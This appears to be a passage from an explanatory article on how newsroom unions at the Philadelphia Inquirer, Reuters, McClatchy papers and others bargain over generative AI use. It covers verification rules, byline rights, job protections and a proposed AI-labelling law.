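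The *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s contract, which members ratified on 2 October, regulates AI drafting without banning it. Union members must take part in creating or verifying any AI-generated content, and they can remove their bylines from it (Perez-Castells, 2026, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections*). A committee of union and company representatives will discuss AI every month. Of the 160 members who voted, 156 approved the contract. Another 78 were eligible but didn't vote.

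Under these terms, the *Inquirer* could open a rewrite desk like Cleveland's, as long as union members checked the drafts. The verification rule is valuable, but it depends on the paper knowing that AI was involved. The rule might not have caught the *Inquirer*'s syndicated list of nonexistent books, which arrived as finished work.

Reuters is the closest comparison with the AP, since it is also a news agency that sells its work to technology companies. On 16 November its American union, which represents nearly 300 people, voted to authorise a strike, with nearly 96 percent turnout and 94 percent of voters in favour. According to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026), management had rejected adequate human oversight of AI content, reasonable compensation for people whose jobs AI might eliminate, and a share of the money from licensing journalists'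 work to AI companies.

An open-ended walkout would have been the first at Reuters since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). Reuters and the union reached a tentative three-year deal on 7 December, three weeks after the strike authorization vote. The deal includes a 12 percent pay rise and what the union calls new guardrails on AI (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). Members were due to vote on it the next day (Roush, 2026, *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal*).

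The timing suggests that the threat of a strike helped after a year of talks had failed. But pay was a large part of the dispute, and "guardrails" could range from mandatory human review to a committee that meets occasionally. The deal is good evidence that Reuters journalists had bargaining power, but until the wording is public, it is hard to tell whether they used that power to restrict AI.

The table compares the reported terms. A blank means that no such term has been reported, though the contract may still contain one.

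| Newsroom | Limits on what AI may do | Notice or human review | Protection for jobs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Two products withdrawn | 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight | Bargaining before tools that could cause layoffs | Contract from 2024, enforced in 2025 |
| ProPublica | Promise of no digital replicas | In company principles only | | No contract as of 30 April 2026 |
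| Skagit papers | | Notice of rule changes, bargaining over effects | | Two-year contract from September 2026 |
| Seattle Times | No interviewing or writing by AI | | Refused, according to the union | Still in talks on 1 October 2026 |
| Philadelphia Inquirer | No realistic AI images or video in its journalism, no imitation of staff without consent | Union members must help create or verify AI content | | Contract until 2029 |
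| Reuters | Not public | Not public | Not public | Tentative deal, 7 December 2026 |

Unions have had the most success negotiating terms on notice, review and bylines, which require relatively little of employers, and the least success protecting jobs. The AP's contract bans using generative AI to enable a layoff, which is a stronger job protection than any reported from these newsrooms.

### The newsrooms that contracts don't reach

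The best counterargument for Rinehart's side is that contracts bind only newsrooms with unions. The Plain Dealer's union unit had dissolved in 2020, so Quinn could set up his rewrite desk without negotiating with a union. The small local papers where Russell and colleagues found the most AI text are also least able to afford a long dispute. If publishers adopt AI first where staff are least able to object, the victories at Politico and in Philadelphia may have little effect on the total amount of AI-written news.

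A newsroom without a union can form one, though, and the spread of AI helped prompt journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* to do so. Reporters there had no contractual right to keep their names off McClatchy's AI stories. Less than four months after unionising, the journalists ratified a first contract with stronger AI protections, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract*. Josh Moyer, one of the organisers, said AI was one of their two priorities and credited earlier unions' work for the speed of the deal.

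Contracts also expire, and the technology may change greatly before they do. The Skagit agreement lasts two years and the *Inquirer*'s about three. Reuters journalists had been working under an expired contract since December 2025. But when a contract expires, the union can ask for more, as the Reuters union did. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told Columbia Journalism Review that unions should fight now, because contracts that give journalists no say over AI could quickly become the industry standard.

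Rules about AI, such as a reporter's right to keep her name off an AI article, don't keep a newsroom open or fully staffed. In September, McClatchy laid off about 40 percent of the workers the NewsGuild represents there, according to the union's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The layoffs included three of the four editors at the *Idaho Statesman*, Mills Rodrigo found. Earlier in the year, McClatchy had defended its use of AI by pointing out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before.

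McClatchy sets AI policy for the whole chain, but its papers can't bargain as one group, so each union has to negotiate over that policy separately. Even the *Sacramento Bee*'s successful byline protest affected only the *Bee*.

A law could cover newsrooms that have no union. A bill proposed in New York would require labels on AI-made news. The 2025 audit found only seven disclosures in 200 articles. A labelling rule might discourage AI drafting, since readers tend to trust labelled articles less, but it wouldn't protect jobs or limit how much AI text publishers could use.

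The effect of such a law would depend largely on how it defined AI-made news. Vetter told McClatchy's staff that if a reporter "substantially" reworked one of the tool's drafts, the company might not need to mention AI. If the law were loosely worded, publishers could likewise avoid the label by having someone edit each draft just enough. A strict law might require a label on every human-written story with an AI-suggested headline, and readers would soon learn to ignore the labels.
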